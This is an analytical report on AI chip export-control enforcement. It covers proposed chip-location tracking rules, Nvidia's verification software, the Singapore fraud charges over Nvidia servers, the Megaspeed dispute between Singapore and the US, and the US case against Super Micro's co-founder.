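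Supporters want to attach the act to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, because Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker who had to agree. By 4 December Congress had not released the final text, so the act was not yet law. Faisal's summary of it, "location tracking or inventory monitoring", suggests that the flexible definition had survived.

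### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's technical staff had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

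Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, but Nvidia's own conduct supports his case. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia said it already covered more than 100,000 chips. It uses server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

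That announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, though the objection may still have some force for older chips. Voltgrid News reports that, according to Nvidia, the signed reports behind Fleet Intelligence work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100. It also mentions a warning that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses.

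A feature that answers outside queries could also give hackers a way in, and foreign customers may suspect that it reports more than the chip's location. In Grunewald and Fist's design, the owner decides when to run the check, and the chip designer learns only roughly where the chip is. This addresses the worry about surveillance well but is less convincing on hacking, since any new firmware can contain mistakes.

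Chinese customers have the most obvious reason to distrust a chip that reports to an American company, and Nvidia could lose lawful sales as a result. Losing those sales would not make the checks less effective at finding smuggled chips. The Chinese government made a broader public complaint in July 2026, when it denounced the plan to put the chip measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

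Rehman argues that the act requires too little. Owners may know when to expect periodic inspections and can move the evidence beforehand, so Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the chips from the US$120 million order in the CNAS paper sat in a Malaysian data centre for some weeks, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect, and then went to China. An inspection during those weeks would have found nothing wrong. Signal checks can run every day at little cost, but the committee's version of the act lets Commerce choose audits instead.

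### What verification could have shown in Singapore

If the servers in the Singapore case had had working location checks, investigators would not have had to wait for an anonymous tip-off. Chips that left Southeast Asia would no longer have responded quickly to a server in Singapore, so Nvidia or BIS could have seen which chips had left and when. These records would have helped establish whether the servers travelled on from Malaysia, a question Shanmugam could not answer.

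Location checks would have been less useful for proving the charges. Prosecutors have to prove that the men lied about the end user, and a chip can be in a permitted country while the wrong company uses it. If the servers had stayed in Johor with an undeclared customer, they would have passed every location check, even though the statement to Dell or Super Micro was false.

Nvidia's current programme would also have missed much of this trade. The alleged false statements date from 2023 and 2024, when smugglers usually sought the H100, and Fleet Intelligence's signed reports do not work on that chip. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, so it would not cover a buyer who claimed to want the servers for its own business.

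Location checks also miss chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, because the chips stay where the exporter said they would be. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 covers large rentals of this kind, and data centres already over its limit have until 17 February 2027, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Enforcing the rule requires knowing who the customers are. Nvidia now reportedly asks neoclouds for a customer list before it allocates any chips, but the neoclouds write these lists themselves.

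## The wider charges of 2026 and the dispute over evidence

By November 2026 the Singapore case had grown from three men to five people and six companies. That month the Singapore government complained publicly that it had received little American help in getting evidence about Super Micro. The complaint arose from its investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company that had reportedly imported Nvidia hardware worth more than ten times the hardware in the original case.

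### The charges of April and July

In April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of the Aperia Group, with fraud. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that on 1 July police announced false representation charges against three companies in the group (Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and A-Speed Infotech) and against Li Ming's company, Luxuriate Your Life.

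Prosecutors now allege that the deception lasted longer and involved more suppliers than in the 2025 charges, which covered only 2024 and did not name the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus. They say that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. If the new allegations are true, the three were still misleading suppliers in the month when police raided their offices, or shortly before.

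Li allegedly made false statements to Super Micro twice in November 2023. He said he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, which police say he controlled, and that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. He also faces a new charge of fraudulent trading, which means running a business for a fraudulent purpose.

Both sets of allegations start a month after the United States stopped sales of the A800 and H800 to China. This timing fits CSIS's account of when smuggling became worthwhile, but it is weak evidence because the fraud offence was then only a few months old and could not cover statements made much earlier.

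The money-laundering charges concern what the accused did with the proceeds. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Wei allegedly put more than S$38 million into a house between July and October 2024 and received about S$3.2 million more in two bank accounts. The first sum is consistent with the eight-figure dividend prosecutors mentioned in March 2025. Lim and Woon face one charge each over about S$1.2 million in their personal accounts.

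Police took about S$1 million from bank accounts, and a police order prevents anyone from selling the house, which is worth an estimated S$55 million. The S$56 million in seized assets reported in headlines includes both.

### 917 servers

The fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges on 13 November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Superphi, where he was then a director, and NJ Global Financial, where he was chief operating officer, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. It calls the charges fraud in some places and money laundering in others. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) says he was charged with consenting to money laundering by the two companies. The maximum sentence of ten years per charge supports CNA's version, since the maximum for fraud is 20 years.

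The alleged proceeds of crime in these charges are the servers themselves. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that Aperia International had obtained them by fraud.

If the 917 servers were eight-chip H100 models at the US$300,000 each used above, they would be worth about US$275 million. That is slightly more than the US$250 million that prosecutors had attributed to Wei's and Woon's cases, which suggests that Shi's companies may have taken most of what Aperia bought. But the charges now cover a longer period and another supplier, and nobody has published the server models or prices.

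The transactions also help prosecutors show that Aperia was not the end user, because it is hard to believe that a company buying servers for itself changed its plans and sold a batch 41 times. Where the servers went afterwards is still not public.

| Accused | Fraud by false representation | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | 8 charges | 3 charges |
| Aaron Woon | Charged | 1 charge |
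| Jenny Lim | Charged | 1 charge |
| Li Ming (also fraudulent trading) | Charged | None reported |
| Shi Bingzhe | None reported | 41 charges |
| Aperia International | 5 charges | None reported |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | 2 charges | None reported |
| A-Speed Infotech | 1 charge | None reported |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Charged | None reported |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | None reported | Charged |

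The lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said that the transactions had to comply with the rules of several countries. Even if a statement was false, confusion about American rules could help the defence argue that nobody was dishonest. A cloud company that rents out its servers might sincerely call itself the end user even though its customers do the computing. A company that sold the servers to other companies would find it much harder to argue that it had made that claim sincerely.

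The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the three companies for 14 August. By early December 2026 no trial date, guilty plea or verdict had become public for any of the accused.

### Two accounts of the Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is incorporated in Singapore and has offices in Johor, Malaysia. The Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November 2026 that Megaspeed was among the companies that police and customs officers began investigating in February 2025. The officers suspected false declarations in connection with the purchase of servers, and police wanted to know whether the servers had left Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared.

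Four days later the US Commerce and Justice Departments gave their own account in a joint statement (Department of Justice, 2026). It shows that American officials had been interested in Megaspeed for longer than Singaporean officials had.

| Date | Event | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department starts investigating Megaspeed for possible export control violations | United States |
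| February 2025 | Singapore starts investigating several companies, including Megaspeed | Singapore |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | United States |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | United States |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS officials carry out a check at Megaspeed, and Singapore police interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Both (only Singapore gives the exact date) |
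| 7 July 2025 | Singapore asks US authorities for help in securing Super Micro's cooperation | Singapore |
| From September 2025 | Singapore repeats the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI | Singapore |
| February 2026 | Singapore concludes its investigation of Huang, who leaves the country | Singapore |

The two governments describe the June check differently. Singapore's ministry calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification, which is a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. The US agencies call it an enforcement action that BIS conducted "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials". Both descriptions could be accurate, because Singapore's police were there to interview Huang on the same day. Neither government has disclosed the result.

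Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed that day. Yet Shanmugam had announced on 3 March that Singapore was asking the United States for help with its server investigation. If the ministry's account is right, US officials did not tell Singapore for more than three months that they were investigating one of the companies involved. The two friendly governments therefore investigated the same company separately for about four months. This is not necessarily evidence of bad faith, because US officials may have wanted to avoid alerting suspects, and Singapore's request may not have named Megaspeed.

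### The request for help with Super Micro

The ministry says that police needed information about Super Micro, that the company gave "limited cooperation", and that Singapore had "to date received limited information or assistance" after asking the US authorities for help.

Super Micro disputes this. A spokesperson told Gerut (2026), in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend*, that the company had engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer". The first claim does not contradict Singapore's complaint, because a company can respond to every request without handing over the documents investigators want. Super Micro also chose its words carefully, saying it had "fully cooperated" with American and Taiwanese officials but had been "engaging with" requests from Singapore.

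The second claim rebuts a statement the ministry did not make. The ministry said that information about Super Micro was relevant to the police investigations, which include the Aperia and Li cases. Super Micro is one of the suppliers the accused allegedly deceived in those cases. Its servers could also have reached Megaspeed through another buyer, even if Megaspeed never ordered from Super Micro directly.

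When The Straits Times asked about cooperation with Singapore, the US State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department pointed to its March announcement of charges against Super Micro's co-founder (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the case with Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau in Washington on a visit that began on the day of the complaint. They agreed to keep talking but disclosed no next steps.

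The joint statement promised to correct inaccurate information in public reporting but neither confirmed nor denied that Singapore had asked for help. One possible explanation is that US investigators were preparing a case against people connected with Super Micro and did not want to share evidence before making arrests. No US agency has said so, and this would not easily explain why Singapore was still complaining eight months after the arrests.

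### The outcome for Alice Huang

Singapore investigated Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, because she was Megaspeed's chief executive and one of its main controllers. Police held her passport from 24 June 2025. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded there was not enough evidence that she had committed any offence related to the possibly inaccurate declarations.

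Police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

The decision does not clear Megaspeed, which police are still investigating along with six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since February 2025. It is unclear whether the evidence against Huang was insufficient because she had done nothing wrong or because the relevant records were abroad. The ministry lists its unanswered requests immediately before its decision about her, which may suggest the second explanation, but it does not say that American documents would have changed the result.

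The US Justice Department is still conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. The joint statement announced no charges against the company or Alice Huang and referred only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

### The hearing of 3 December

Congress took up the matter after press reports of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Some US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which he disputes. He resigned in November and returned to the post less than two weeks later.

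On 3 December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). According to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. Lawmakers indicated that they would continue their own investigation.

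Smuggling can happen without the chip designer breaking the law. The Singapore charges rest on a similar assumption about Dell, Super Micro and Asus, since they allege that the buyers lied to these companies. But the official described the evidence the department had at the time, when its investigation of Megaspeed was still open.

### The American case against Super Micro's co-founder

A supplier's own executives may also lie to it. Fortune (2026) reported that on 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations against him, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

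According to the indictment, the three arranged for an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers and falsely state that it was the end user. The servers usually went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The unnamed company bought directly from the manufacturer, so it was not Megaspeed if Super Micro's denial is true.

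The widely quoted figure of US$2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. The indictment specifies that at least US$510 million in servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Even this smaller sum exceeds the US$390 million in the Singapore case.

| | Singapore server case | US case |
|---|---|---|
| Main offence | Fraud by false representation | Conspiracy to violate export controls |
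| Maximum sentence for it | 20 years | 20 years |
| Value of purchases | US$390 million, as of March 2025 | About US$2.5 billion |
| Alleged destination | Malaysia, with nothing further public | China |
| Supplier's role | Deceived by customers | Deceived by customers and its own co-founder |
| Progress | No trial date | One guilty plea, one trial set for March 2027 and one fugitive |

The American prosecutors have also made much more of their evidence public. They describe encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme. They also have surveillance footage of Sun and another broker preparing non-working replica servers for an inspection. The two men used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas. The defendants had allegedly staged thousands of replicas to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff, and later reused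 some for the Commerce Department.

Replicas are a serious problem for post-shipment verification, the kind of check BIS made at Megaspeed. An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels could mistake them for the real thing, although a replica could not pass an electronic location check.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it was a victim of the scheme.

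No public document connects Liaw with the sales to Aperia or Luxuriate Your Life. If someone at a supplier knew the truth about those orders, that would embarrass the supplier but would not necessarily defeat the Singapore charges, because the fraud offence does not require that anyone was deceived.

US export controls also continue to apply to goods after they leave the country, so American prosecutors can treat a shipment from Southeast Asia to China as an offence in itself, whereas Singapore's fraud law applies to the deception. Prosecutors in Taiwan have similarly relied on dishonesty offences. In August 2026 they indicted nine people, including former employees of Super Micro and Nvidia, for breach of trust and forgery involving 130 servers, 74 of which reached China, according to Gerut.

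### What trade records add

The Washington research group C4ADS (2026), which studies illicit networks, searched trade data and Chinese government records, rather than court cases, for smuggled chips. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about US$13.4 million in total, an average of US$268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

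The finding shows that restricted chips traveled from Malaysia to China in the years covered by the Singapore charges, but not that Aperia's servers were among them. The total is about 3% of the value of the Singapore case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so it would have missed those smuggled in unmarked boxes with false paperwork.

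C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, citing press reports that it was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with US$4.6 billion in imports between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found that the company had a complicated ownership structure and that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. These possible ties are a reason to investigate Megaspeed, since a Chinese parent would have brought its purchases under the licence rules, but ownership does not show where the hardware went.

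### Evidence in several countries

The Aperia and Megaspeed investigations probably differ largely because of where the evidence is. Prosecutors can use Aperia's dealings with Shi's companies, which they have also been able to charge in Singapore, to try to show that Aperia was not the end user. The suspected false declarations in the Megaspeed investigation concern where the servers went after Malaysia, so police need records from abroad to show that any of them were false.

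Singapore cannot compel a foreign supplier, the Malaysian authorities or the final recipient to hand over those records. American prosecutors have more influence over a supplier in California, but they also depend on other governments to question witnesses and to find suspects such as Chang, who is still a fugitive.

Poor coordination therefore hurts both sides. Alice Huang was in Singapore for eight months while the United States was investigating her company, and Singapore let her go three weeks before the Liaw indictment became public. Prosecutors in Manhattan are now reportedly examining whether businesses linked to her helped smuggle Super Micro hardware into China. They may yet want to question her, but she is no longer in Singapore, where police could require her to stay.
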